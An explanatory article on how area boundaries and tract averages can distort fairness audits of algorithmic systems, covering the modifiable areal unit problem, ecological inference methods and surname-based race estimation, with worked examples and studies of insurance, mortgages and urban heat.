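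Rankings can change with the size of the areas used, because large areas hide more segregation in some cities than in others. Gupta and colleagues compared American metropolitan areas by how segregated wealthy households are from everyone else. Memphis's index rose from 0.582 by tract to 0.648 by block group, but its rank fell from 5th to 54th because the index rose more elsewhere. Charlotte fell from 29th to 151st.

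A 2015 report by Richard Florida and Charlotta Mellander, based on tracts, ranked Tallahassee, Florida, as the most economically segregated metro in the United States. City leaders disputed the ranking, and residents questioned a 30-year redevelopment programme. Gupta and colleagues later used a narrower measure, the segregation of the wealthy, and ranked Tallahassee 14th by tract and 92nd by block group. Some of the difference may be noise, since surveys reach fewer households in each block group and random error raises the index. But a ranking of cities, or of companies' service areas, can clearly depend on which unit is used, and few readers would think to ask about it.

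Gupta and colleagues also tested the effect of size by drawing their own boundaries. Using a synthetic data set of about two million Minnesota households, modelled on census incomes, they generated areas with target populations of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. All three sizes are within the range the Census Bureau allows for tracts. As the target population increased, the average Gini index fell from 0.213 to 0.203 to 0.196. Theil's L, another inequality measure, fell by 15% from the smallest size to the largest.

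### A thousand maps of Iowa

The two maps of the ring give the most extreme results possible. In *A Million or so Correlation Coefficients* (1979), Openshaw and Taylor repeatedly grouped Iowa's 99 counties into larger zones to find out how much results vary across ordinary maps. They measured the correlation between the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote and the share of residents over 65, which was 0.35 across the original counties.

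To draw a random map, they start with one county for each zone they want. They then pick one of the growing zones at random, add one of its unassigned neighbours, and repeat until every county belongs to a zone. Finally, they work out the two percentages for each zone and calculate the correlation. The counties never change, so any change in the result comes from the boundaries.

Researchers who repeated the experiment in 2026 drew 1,000 maps for each number of zones. They used residents over 60 and slightly different data, so their county correlation was 0.22:

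| Zones | Lowest correlation | Average | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 48 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 24 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 12 | −0.18 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 6 | −0.36 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

The scale effect appears down the "Average" column, and the zoning effect appears across each row. With six zones, someone could publish almost any correlation from moderately negative to nearly perfectly positive by choosing the map. The extremes are rare, since they are the furthest of 1,000 maps, but even with 24 zones a typical map's correlation was about 0.12 away from the average. The amount of variation a map discarded did not predict its result, since maps that lost similar amounts gave very different correlations.

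An audit of one average county, with its 27 tracts, has about as many data points as the 24-zone maps. Its results won't necessarily vary as much, because the amount of variation depends on the data. A national audit with tens of thousands of tracts is much less vulnerable to the accidental placement of a few boundaries, although a scale effect would remain.

*The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, reports that artificial data on the Iowa county map behaved much like Openshaw and Taylor's data, so the pattern doesn't seem specific to Iowa's voters. It also reports that the behaviour depended somewhat on how strongly each variable clustered, meaning how alike neighbouring places were. This influence was most visible when both variables clustered equally or when the original correlation was zero. When one variable clustered more than the other, clustering wasn't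 enough to predict how the correlation would change. An auditor therefore can't correct for the MAUP by measuring the clustering in the data and applying a formula.

### Random grids and published studies

More recent tests cover regression, the method most audits use. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random values for one outcome and two explanatory variables. Each value was 0, 1 or missing. They grouped the cells into squares of 4, 16, 25 or 100 cells, then changed the zoning by sliding the squares east or south one cell at a time. They ran the test once with all combinations of values equally likely, and once with some more likely than others.

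In the uneven data, one explanatory variable had a significant negative association with the outcome across single cells, but a significant positive one on most of the maps of larger squares. Missing values may be part of the reason. A regression on single cells must drop any cell with a missing value, whereas the average for a square can still use the remaining values. The same issue arises in audits that have outcomes for only some addresses in a tract.

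The team then checked how often a result changed between significant and not significant when they switched to a different map. The appendix to *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* gives the counts:

| Results that changed | First variable | Second variable |
|---|---|---|
| Different scale, even data | 2 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Different scale, uneven data | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Squares moved by one cell, even data | 8 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
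| Squares moved by one cell, uneven data | 4 of 80 | 28 of 80 |

In the bottom row, the same random process produced both variables, yet moving the squares by one cell changed 5% of the results for one and 35% for the other. An auditor who tries one alternative map and gets the same answer has some evidence that the result is stable, but still can't tell how sensitive the data are to boundary changes.

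These counts probably overstate the practical problem, though, because an estimate can cross the significance threshold while hardly changing. No estimate went from significantly positive to significantly negative.

The same caution applies to the two published studies that Lee and colleagues re-analysed. One, by Colantone and Stanig, used 167 small regions and found that British regions hit harder by Chinese imports voted more heavily for Brexit. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with 39 larger regions, the main result held, but it lost significance in two of six models with additional controls. Recent immigration had no significant association with the vote across the small regions, but in several models it had a negative association across the large ones.

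In a companion analysis of 16,331 survey respondents, the effect of imports was significant with small regions, not significant with medium-sized regions and significant again with the largest:

| Regions used to measure imports | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.246 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.338 | 0.210 |
| Large | 1.062 | 0.527 |

In the middle row, the effect grew, but the standard error doubled. The original models compared regions only with others in the same part of Britain. The versions with the largest regions and the analysis of 39 regions dropped that restriction, so some of the difference may come from that change rather than from the boundaries.

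In the other study, Anoll asked how much social credit Americans give to people who vote or attend rallies, and whether this depends on who lives nearby. She measured neighbourhoods by five-digit ZIP code, while Lee and colleagues used the larger areas that share the first three digits. With the larger areas, the estimated effect of the Black share of the neighbourhood on the credit given to rally-goers fell only slightly, from 0.058 to 0.052, but its standard error rose from 0.025 to 0.039, which made the effect statistically insignificant. If an audit by county finds no significant disparity where an audit by tract found one, auditors should first compare the sizes of the two estimates.

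Statistical models that allow for similarity between neighbouring areas didn't remove the problem either. Lee and colleagues used several to predict the Democratic vote from income and home working in California's 58 counties and in its 53 congressional districts. The results for counties and districts still differed significantly in many cases.

Few researchers test whether their results hold with different areas. Lee and colleagues reviewed five years of two leading political science journals and found 112 articles that could plausibly have used different areas. Only 14 articles in the review ran such a test.

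### Different scales, different questions

Some geographers don't regard this as a problem. According to Wong, they think data at different scales should give different results because different processes operate at each scale. Mennis partly agrees. He argues that a result seen at only one scale isn't necessarily invalid, and that comparing scales can help show where a process operates, but he adds that chance can also make a result significant at some scales and not others.

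For scale, this view has a lot to recommend it. Suppose a car insurer sets a base price for each county and then adjusts it by tract. Two counties have two tracts each, all with the same population:

| | Minority share | Average premium |
|---|---|---|
| County X, tract 1 | 80% | $1,180 |
| County X, tract 2 | 40% | $1,220 |
| County Y, tract 1 | 40% | $980 |
| County Y, tract 2 | 0% | $1,020 |

Between the counties, premiums rise by $5 for each percentage point of minority share, but within each county they fall by $1 per point. A regression across all four tracts mixes the two effects and gives a rise of $2 per point. All three figures are correct. The county base prices put minority residents at a disadvantage, and the tract adjustments slightly reduce it. The $2 figure alone would be the least useful to a regulator, who would want to know both effects because the remedy lies in the base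 prices.

This works because the counties and tracts mean something to the insurer. Lee and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that if there is a good reason why only one set of areas fits the question, results from other sets are irrelevant. Their example is research on drug violence in Mexico. Some studies link murders to which party controls the municipal government, so the municipality is the right unit. Another links murders to income inequality without an explanation of how one leads to the other. Inequality could matter in a street, a city or a state, so there is no particular reason to use municipalities in that study.

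If a delivery company decides ZIP code by ZIP code where to offer a service, an auditor can study ZIP codes and ignore what would happen with other boundaries. The same applies to a police department that uses software to assign patrols to its beats, as long as the question is how the department treats different beats. Using smaller areas than the company does can make the audit less reliable. If the company makes one decision for a ZIP code containing ten tracts, a regression that treats the tracts as ten separate decisions can understate its standard error by a factor of up to about three. Errors in the location of addresses also matter more when areas are smaller.

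Differences in scale can't explain why maps A and B of the ring give different results, because both maps have the same number of areas, each with the same population. If nobody makes decisions for pairs of blocks, neither map helps answer a question that anyone has asked. If an investigations team works in the pairs on map A, it is true and worth reporting that the system flags more people in the pairs with more minority residents. But this isn't evidence that the system flags minority residents more often than other residents, because it flags 20% of both groups.

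An auditor can reasonably start with tracts because the Census Bureau publishes data for them, but that convenience doesn't justify dismissing a different result from block groups or ZIP codes. Many pricing and valuation models combine dozens of inputs measured at different scales, and outsiders often don't know which ones matter. In such cases the tract result is one of several that the same data could have produced, and the auditor needs to find out how much the others differ from it.

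## Why tract averages can misstate differences between groups of people

Even if an auditor could set the MAUP aside by settling which map to use, tract averages could still misstate differences between groups of people. Suppose a welfare agency publishes the share of residents its fraud-detection system flags in each tract, but no individual records. Census data give the number of Black residents in each tract, but neither source shows how many of the flagged residents are Black.

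Statisticians use the term "ecological inference" for estimating differences between groups of people from tract averages, because the data describe people's surroundings instead of the people themselves. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between areas also holds between individuals.

### Literacy in the 1930 census

The correlations that Robinson calculated across states came from a census that also recorded race, birthplace and literacy person by person. Robinson could therefore compare the two levels for the 97 million Americans aged ten and over:

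| | Across states | Across individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being born abroad and being illiterate | −0.526 | 0.118 |

The state figures exaggerated the relationship between race and illiteracy and reversed the one between birthplace and illiteracy. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, yet 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. Native-born people made up 86% of the population, so they largely determined each state's rate, and immigrants tended to live in states where that rate was low.

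Robinson traced the problem to the fact that area totals don't show how many people belong to both groups being counted. In New England, the census counted 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. Those totals would be the same whether all of the Black residents were illiterate or none were. Individual records were needed to show that 4,000 of them, or about 5%, were illiterate.

### What the totals rule out

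Totals are more informative about group rates in some tracts than in others. Suppose that, of every 100 residents in a tract, 40 are Black and the system flags 30. The rate for Black residents could be anywhere from zero, if none of the flagged residents are Black, to 75% (30 of 40), if all of them are.

Suppose a system flags 30 of the 100 residents of a tract, and 90 of the residents are Black. At most 10 of the flagged people are not Black, so at least 20 are Black. The rate for Black residents is therefore between 22% (20/90) and 33% (30/90).

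Duncan and Davis published this reasoning in 1953. If $x_i$ is the Black share of tract $i$, $y_i$ the flag rate and $B_i$ the unknown rate for Black residents, their bounds are

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{y_i-(1-x_i)}{x_i}\right) \le B_i \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{y_i}{x_i}\right).$$

Replacing $x_i$ with $1-x_i$ throughout gives the bounds for everyone else. With 30% flagged, they are:

| Black share of tract | Rate for Black residents | Rate for other residents |
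|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0–100% | 22–33% |
| 40% | 0–75% | 0–50% |
| 90% | 22–33% | 0–100% |

In the tract that is 90% Black, the average limits the rate for Black residents to a narrow range but puts no limit on the rate for other residents. The gap between the two groups could be anything from 78 points in Black residents' favour to 33 points against them. The auditor gets bounds for a whole city by adding up the lowest possible numbers from every tract, then the highest.

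The bounds need almost no assumptions, but $x_i$ has to describe the people the system assessed. Suppose 40% of a tract's residents are Black, 60% of its benefit claimants are Black, and the system flags 30% of claimants. The upper limit on the share of Black claimants flagged is 50%, but using the residents' figure would give 75%.

### Goodman's regression

Bounds this wide rarely satisfy anyone, so researchers usually want a single estimate. The most common method is Goodman's regression, also from 1953. It starts from an identity that holds in every tract:

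$$y_i = x_i B_i + (1-x_i) W_i,$$

where $W_i$ is the rate for residents who are not Black. Each tract supplies one equation with two unknowns. Goodman's solution is to assume that each group has the same rate everywhere, $B$ and $W$, which turns the identity into a straight line:

$$y_i = W + (B-W)x_i.$$

The auditor fits this line through the tracts and uses its slope as the estimate of the gap between the groups. The rates can vary from tract to tract without biasing the estimate, as long as the variation is unrelated to the tract's racial make-up or population.

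Now suppose the system ignores individuals and flags everyone in a tract at the same rate: 10% plus 20% times the Black share. Two tracts of equal size are 20% and 80% Black, so their flag rates are 14% and 26%. The regression gives

$$\frac{0.26-0.14}{0.80-0.20} = 0.20,$$

a 20-point gap, with Black residents at 30% and others at 10%. But there is no gap at all within either tract. Across both tracts, the system flags 0.2(14%) + 0.8(26%) = 23.6% of Black residents and 0.8(14%) + 0.2(26%) = 16.4% of others. The true gap is 7.2 points. The other 12.8 points are aggregation bias, the difference between a relationship measured on area averages and the same relationship among individuals.

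More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. At least three quite different systems produce flag rates of 14% and 26% in these tracts:

| System | 20% Black tract: Black / other | 80% Black tract: Black / other | Overall: Black / other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-based | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% | 20 points |
| Tract-based | 14% / 14% | 26% / 26% | 23.6% / 16.4% | 7.2 points |
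| Opposing | 10% / 15% | 22.5% / 40% | 20% / 20% | None |

The opposing system flags Black residents less often than their neighbours in both tracts, but flags both groups more often in the mostly Black tract, and the two effects cancel out. The Duncan-Davis bounds allow an even wider range for the overall gap, from −28 to +40 points.

A good fit doesn't help either. Suppose every tract has the same gap $d$ between neighbours, and both groups' rates rise by $c$ as the Black share goes from zero to one, so that $W_i = a + cx_i$ and $B_i = W_i + d$. Substituting these into the identity gives

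$$y_i = a + (c+d)x_i.$$

The tracts lie exactly on a straight line whatever the values of $c$ and $d$, and the slope of that line is $c + d$. Goodman's regression assumes that the whole slope is $d$.

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) plots the county vote for George Wallace, a segregationist candidate in the 1968 presidential election, against the Black share of the population. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties with more Black residents, so Goodman's regression would suggest that Black voters preferred him. But in a survey at the time, 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for him. His support came from white voters, and in North Carolina it was strongest among those in counties with many Black residents.

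### The opposite assumption

The neighbourhood model assumes the opposite, that people in the same area have the same rate whatever their race. Freedman and colleagues introduced it in 1991. According to King's *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), they had served as expert witnesses and wanted to undermine confidence in Goodman's method more than to offer a replacement. They showed that both models can fit the same data equally well but lead to entirely different conclusions.

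The two estimates have a fixed relationship, which Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, set out. If the regression weights tracts by population,

$$\text{neighbourhood gap} = \gamma \times \text{regression gap}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the fraction of the variation in race that lies between tracts, the same quantity as $\eta_x^2$ in Robinson's formula. In the example, $\gamma$ = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, and 0.36 × 20 = 7.2. The approval rates for tracts A and B at the start fitted two different gaps for the same reason. The 10-point gap was the neighbourhood estimate and the 40-point gap was the regression estimate, with $\gamma$ = 0.25.

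If there is a real gap between the groups, at least one of the two methods must be wrong, and both may be. King also objects that the neighbourhood assumption depends on the boundaries. Even if it holds for one set of areas, it would hold for a regrouping of them only by coincidence. In the ring of blocks, for example, it held for single blocks but not for the pairs on map A, where it produced the false 4-point gap.

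### Using the likely direction

An auditor may not know how large the two effects are but may have good reason to think they point the same way. For example, a system might flag Black residents more often than their neighbours and also flag everyone more often in mostly Black tracts. Elzayn and colleagues proved that the true gap then lies between the neighbourhood estimate and either the regression estimate or the Duncan-Davis limit, whichever is tighter. For the two tracts, that range is 7.2 to 20 points.

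Researchers compared Covid-19 vaccination rates among Republicans and Democrats using data from 3,115 American counties. The Duncan-Davis bounds could not rule out equal rates. Assuming that local policies and norms reinforced any difference between the parties' supporters narrowed the range for the gap by about two thirds, and put the rate at 61–81% for Democrats and 33–56% for Republicans. To check the assumption, the researchers linked about a million health records to voter registrations and found that the party difference and the local influences did point the same way.

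The opposing system in the table breaks this assumption, and its true gap of zero falls outside the range. A system like the one used by the insurer in the previous section, whose county prices and tract adjustments worked in opposite directions, would also break it. An auditor needs some evidence about how the system works, or a sample of individual records, before relying on the narrower range.

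### What King's method adds

King's method combines the bounds with a statistical model. For each tract, the identity limits the two unknown rates to a different line of possible pairs. In the tract that is 40% Black with 30% flagged, if the rate for Black residents is zero, the rate for other residents is 50%. If the rate for Black residents is 30%, the rate for others is also 30%, and if it is 75%, the rate for others is zero.

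King then assumes that the true pairs for all tracts come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%. Five numbers describe the distribution: an average and a spread for each group's rate, and the correlation between the two rates. The model estimates these numbers from all the tracts together, and the resulting distribution shows which points on each tract's line are most plausible. For instance, if other tracts suggest that the rate for Black residents is usually around 35%, points near 35% on this tract's line become more plausible. Drawing many random points from the most plausible stretch of each line gives a range of uncertainty for the tract, and adding up the draws across tracts gives a range for the city.

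King's method prevents impossible results, such as the estimates of −20% of African Americans voting that King notes older methods could produce. It also gives estimates for individual tracts, with a margin of uncertainty that remains however many tracts there are.

The basic version of King's method still assumes that each group's rate is unrelated to a tract's racial composition. If they are related, the estimates for every tract can fall within their bounds and the overall estimate can still be wrong. King offers extensions that relax this assumption, including one that lets the average rates depend on other characteristics of the area.

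### Adding characteristics of the area

In *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025) assume only that group rates are unrelated to racial composition and population size among areas that are alike in other measured ways, such as income, density and location. In a study of air pollution, Goodman's assumption would mean that a poor resident of Los Angeles breathes the same air, on average, as a poor resident of rural Montana. The assumption is much more believable when it is limited to areas with similar locations and densities.

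In its simplest form, the calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a regression that lets each group's rate vary with the characteristics of the area.
2. Predict what each tract's rate would be if all its residents belonged to one group and nothing else about the tract changed.
3. Average those predictions, weighting each tract by the number of people from that group who live there.

The result is still the overall gap between the groups. Using income in the first step doesn't remove the part that comes from income, because the third step restores each group's actual distribution across tracts.

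The full method uses flexible curves instead of straight lines for the characteristics. It also adds a correction from a second model, so that a mistake in one of the two models need not bias the answer. In a test on 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 areas each, the methods performed as follows:

| Method | Typical error | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman, race only | 5.4 points | 31% |
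| King, race only | 5.1 points | 22% |
| King, with area characteristics | 1.6 points | 74% |
| Goodman, with area characteristics | 1.4 points | 86% |
| McCartan and Kuriwaki | 1.3 points | 99% |

Including the characteristics reduced the error far more than switching methods did. But the simulation favoured including them, because the researchers generated data in which the measured characteristics fully accounted for the problem.

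Their test on real data used Florida's voter rolls, which record both race and party. The researchers hid the individual records for 1,759 Miami precincts, estimated Republican registration by race from precinct totals, and compared the estimates with the true figures. This test was harder because the party registration of Hispanic voters in Miami varies between neighbourhoods. In tracts where most Hispanic voters are of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic registrants are Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere.

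A regression on race alone overestimated Republican registration by 9 points for both white and Hispanic voters, and gave negative figures for Black and Asian voters. With 16 characteristics and indicators for local areas, the error fell to 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. The estimate for Asian voters, a small group in Miami, remained unreliable. Estimates for single precincts were much less accurate, with typical errors of 7 points for white voters and 14 for Asian voters.

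One of the two remaining assumptions is that the auditor has measured every characteristic that links racial composition to group rates. This is a strong assumption when auditing a commercial model with undisclosed inputs. The method includes a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured characteristic would have to be to explain away the estimated gap.

The other assumption is that racial composition still varies among areas that are otherwise alike. This can conflict with the need to measure everything relevant. In the Wallace example, Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that the share of a county's population enslaved in 1860 would be an obvious characteristic to include, but it predicts the Black share in 1968 so closely that including it would make the estimate highly unstable. The same problem could arise with tracts in a segregated city if income and race are closely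 related.

A few unusual areas can also dominate the result. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which a regression estimated one group's support for a candidate almost perfectly, at 51%. They then added one precinct where the group made up 90% of voters and all of its members supported the candidate. The group's true overall support rose to only 53%, but the regression estimate was now wrong by more than 40 points.

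Researchers tested established and newer methods on real data that revealed each racial group's partisan leanings. Every method tended to exaggerate the political divide between the groups, partly because Black voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods had too much influence on the estimate for Black voters in general. An audit would exaggerate a disparity in the same way if a system treated everyone worse in mostly Black tracts, as the tract-based system did.

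### Heat that tract averages hide

Averages can also hide the people who are worst affected, and can do so more often for some groups than for others. A study of urban heat shows how large this effect can be. Johnson (2026), in *Census-tract aggregation systematically and inequitably understates urban heat exposure*, compared satellite temperatures for census blocks with tract averages in 54 metropolitan areas, home to 187 million people. He sorted the blocks into five classes from coolest to hottest and classified each tract by its average temperature. He then counted the people whose block was in the hottest class but whose tract was in a cooler one, excluding blocks less than 2°C hotter than their tract figure indicated.

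There were 12.8 million such people, or 6.8% of residents. In the median metropolitan area, non-white residents were 1.46 times as likely as white residents to be among them. In 50 of the 54 areas, this ratio was above 1. It ranged from 0.79 in Riverside, California, to 2.29 in Boston.

The disparity was concentrated at the extremes. Tract averages put 37.8 million people in a cooler class than their own block's, and this larger group was racially representative, with a median ratio of 1.02. An auditor who compared only how often tract averages were wrong for each group would have found little difference.

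The ratio of 1.46 depends on both how many people in each group live in the hottest blocks and how often a cooler tract average hides those blocks. In more segregated metropolitan areas, non-white residents were much more likely than white residents to live in the hottest blocks. But those blocks were more often in tracts that were hot throughout, where the average was reasonably accurate. Segregation therefore had only a modest effect on the ratio.

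Using block groups, which are smaller than tracts, helped somewhat, reducing the hidden population to 8.6 million and the median ratio to 1.36. Johnson also drew 100 random maps of similar-sized areas for each metropolitan area. The hidden population was no larger with the real tracts than with a typical random map, so moving the boundaries would not have helped. Weighting each tract's temperature by where its residents live, instead of averaging over all its land, reduced the hidden population more than block groups did, to 7.9 million, but hardly changed the median ratio, which was 1.43.

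The satellites measure the temperature of roofs, roads and soil rather than air, and their readings are uncertain by 1 to 2°C even under clear skies, according to *HeatCast* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting urban temperatures. Surface readings may also be a poor guide to dangerous heat, as *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) argues. When Johnson counted only blocks at least 4°C hotter than their tract figure, 6.3 million people remained and the median ratio was 1.28. The disparity therefore doesn't depend on differences close to the measurement error, but it concerns how hot people's surroundings are and doesn't measure rates of heatstroke.

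The same thing could happen in an audit of delivery times or police stops. If the worst-served blocks are in the same tract as well-served ones, the tract's average looks ordinary. An auditor who has outcomes by address should look for such blocks before averaging.

### When a finding about places is enough

None of these methods is necessary if the system treats everyone in an area alike. Suppose a delivery company serves a tract that is 20% Black and excludes an equally populous tract that is 80% Black. The service reaches exactly 20% of Black residents and 80% of others, a gap of 60 points. The neighbourhood model's assumption is true here, so the auditor needs only a map of the service and a count of residents. Goodman's regression would report an impossible gap of 167 points.

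However, the areas have to match the company's service boundary. If the boundary cuts through a tract, the auditor needs to know who lives on each side. The calculation also covers only access to the service, not whether the company delivers late to some of the customers it accepts.

An area-level finding is also enough when the complaint is about the place itself. A city council that wants to know why one district has no same-day delivery, or why an automated valuation model undervalues its housing, doesn't need to know how the system treats neighbours of different races. Robinson criticised studies that used area data to learn about individuals, whereas the council is asking about a district. According to Harvard Medical School, public health researchers who later revisited his paper argued that where people live sometimes matters more than who they are.

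In the welfare example, if the agency chooses which tracts to investigate, the complaint may likewise be only about the 12-point difference between the two tracts. To test a complaint that the agency investigates Black claimants more often than their neighbours, the auditor would need to know or estimate each claimant's race.

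## Inferring race from surname and neighbourhood

A welfare agency, lender or insurer that audits its own system knows each person's outcome and usually their name and address. The most common way to estimate race from a name and address is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the 2000s. It starts from the racial make-up of everyone with the same surname, which the Census Bureau publishes for common names, and adjusts it for where the person lives.

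For someone with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$, the probability of belonging to racial group $r$ is

$$\frac{a_r b_r}{\sum_k a_k b_k}.$$

Here $a_r$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and $b_r$ is the share of the whole group that lives in the area, not the group's share of the area's residents. The sum in the denominator covers every group $k$.

Suppose a country has 1 million Black and 4 million white residents, and half of the people with a certain surname are Black. One of them lives in a tract with 2,000 Black and 2,000 white residents. The tract contains 0.2% of the country's Black residents and 0.05% of its white residents, a ratio of 4, so the probability that this person is Black is

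$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.002}{0.5 \times 0.002 + 0.5 \times 0.0005} = 0.80.$$

In a country that is 20% Black, a person is more than 50% likely to be Black if half the people with their surname and half the people in their tract are Black. Both shares are above the national figure, so the surname and the tract are separate pieces of evidence that the person is Black.

If the auditor knows only the county, which has 30,000 Black and 80,000 white residents, the probability that the person is Black falls to 60%. The county holds 3% of the Black population and 2% of the white population, a ratio of 1.5. Both probabilities can be correct, because one describes people with this surname in the tract and the other describes people with this surname in the county. But the modifiable areal unit problem now affects the auditor's estimate of each person's race, even though the outcomes are individual records.

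A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names. It multiplies each group's product in the formula by the share of that group with the person's first name.

### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if surname and location are unrelated within each racial group. For example, a white person called Smith must be as likely to live in a given tract as any other white person. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that this condition can fail for broad categories. The census category "Asian" includes people of Indian and Japanese origin, for instance, and an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than others in the category to live in the eastern United States. Relatives who share a surname may also live near one another, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts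 Regression-Based Fairness Audits*.

BISG also requires the people in the audit to have a similar racial makeup to the population in the census tables. If a lender attracts mostly white applicants from a mixed tract, BISG will overstate the probability that applicants from that tract are Black.

Researchers often test these methods in North Carolina because its voter file records the race that voters report. McCartan and colleagues labelled each of a million voters with their most probable race. The labels were right for 76.2% of voters when BISG used counties, 78.4% with ZIP codes, 78.5% with tracts and 79.6% with blocks. Labelling everyone white would have been right for about 71%. The gain from smaller areas would probably have been larger with complete addresses, since the researchers used county figures for the 27% of records that had no tract or block. On a score that measures the accuracy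 of the probabilities instead of the labels, blocks did slightly worse than tracts, probably because errors in census data matter more in smaller areas.

### From probabilities to a disparity

An auditor can use the probabilities in two main ways. Thresholding gives each person a single label if the probability of one group exceeds a cut-off, and drops anyone who has no such group. Weighting counts each person partly in every group. If $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to a group and $y_i$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the group's estimated approval rate is

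$$\frac{\sum_i p_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out how each method goes wrong. They imagine a lender with 100 applicants from a high-income area, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and 100 from a low-income area with the proportions reversed. The auditor knows only where applicants live, so thresholding labels everyone in the high-income area A and everyone in the low-income area B. The first two rows below are their examples, and the last two extend them:

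| How the lender decides | Approval in high-income area: A / B | Approval in low-income area: A / B | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By area only | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B over neighbours | 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 points | 46 | 18.4 |
| Favours A over neighbours | 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 points | 54 | 21.6 |
| By group only | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% | 40 points | 16 | 6.4 |

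In the first row, thresholding counts the 30 successful B applicants from the high-income area as members of A, and the 30 unsuccessful A applicants from the low-income area as members of B. Both mistakes widen the gap. This is a between-area bias, because the labelling errors follow differences between the areas. In the last row, the areas have no effect of their own, but each label covers members of both groups, which the lender treats differently. This within-area bias shrinks the gap.

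Weighting has only the within-area bias. Let $C$ be the average covariance between belonging to A and being approved among people who look identical to the auditor, and let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the two groups' shares of applicants. Then

$$\text{weighted gap} - \text{true gap} = -\frac{C}{P_A P_B}.$$

In the third row, $C = 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.021$, so weighting understates the gap by $0.021/0.25$, or 8.4 points. With only an address, weighting relies on the neighbourhood model's assumption that neighbours have the same outcomes whatever their race. Surnames help because they can distinguish between neighbours.

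Weighting is accurate if an algorithm uses only surname and location. McCartan and colleagues add that it also works for any other algorithm if the auditor includes all of that algorithm's inputs when estimating race. A company's own auditors may be able to do that, but outsiders rarely know all the inputs.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, inferring race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's tract. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group was a large majority, and those were the applicants whom thresholding labelled correctly.

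Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and made the exaggeration worse. The lower cut-off did better only because the two kinds of bias partly cancelled out, so it might not do better on another dataset.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues studied what happens when an auditor puts inferred race into a regression, as lenders and insurers often do. They took 1,851,858 voters with driving licences from the 100 North Carolina ZIP codes with the most voters, and matched them to average monthly car insurance premiums from a comparison website. The premiums were for a standard customer with a clean record and good credit, driving a 2017 Honda Accord with minimum cover. They varied only by ZIP code, age and gender, so the study measures differences in quoted prices, not in what these voters paid.

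The researchers used BIFSG with ZIP code areas to give each voter the most probable label. About 81% of the labels were correct, but the errors were uneven:

| Self-reported race | Voters | Labelled Black | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 433,825 | 280,480 (65%) | 140,072 (32%) |
| White | 1,238,168 | 82,036 (7%) | 1,126,267 (91%) |

A table like this, with every group included, is a confusion matrix. Xin and colleagues show that it determines how the labels mix the true differences between groups. Let $\beta_k$ be the true average premium of group $k$, $n_{k\to j}$ the number of its members with label $j$, and $\tilde n_j$ the total number of people with that label. If the mislabelled people pay their own group's average, the average for label $j$ is

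$$\tilde\beta_j = \frac{1}{\tilde n_j}\sum_k n_{k\to j}\,\beta_k.$$

Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. But 22% of the people labelled Black from their surname and neighbourhood were white, and 11% of those labelled white were Black. When the smaller groups are included, the formula puts the average premium of people labelled Black $2.08 above the true white average, and that of people labelled white $0.37 above it. The measured gap would be $1.71, about a third too small.

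The paper also proves that the overall variation between groups must shrink if the errors balance, with as many members of group A misclassified as B as members of B misclassified as A. It describes the errors between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced, but Black voters misclassified as white outnumbered white voters misclassified as Black by 1.7 to 1.

The formula's prediction for Black voters was wrong in any case. When the researchers used the labels with the actual premiums, the gap between Black and white voters grew:

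| Monthly premium compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Predicted from mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

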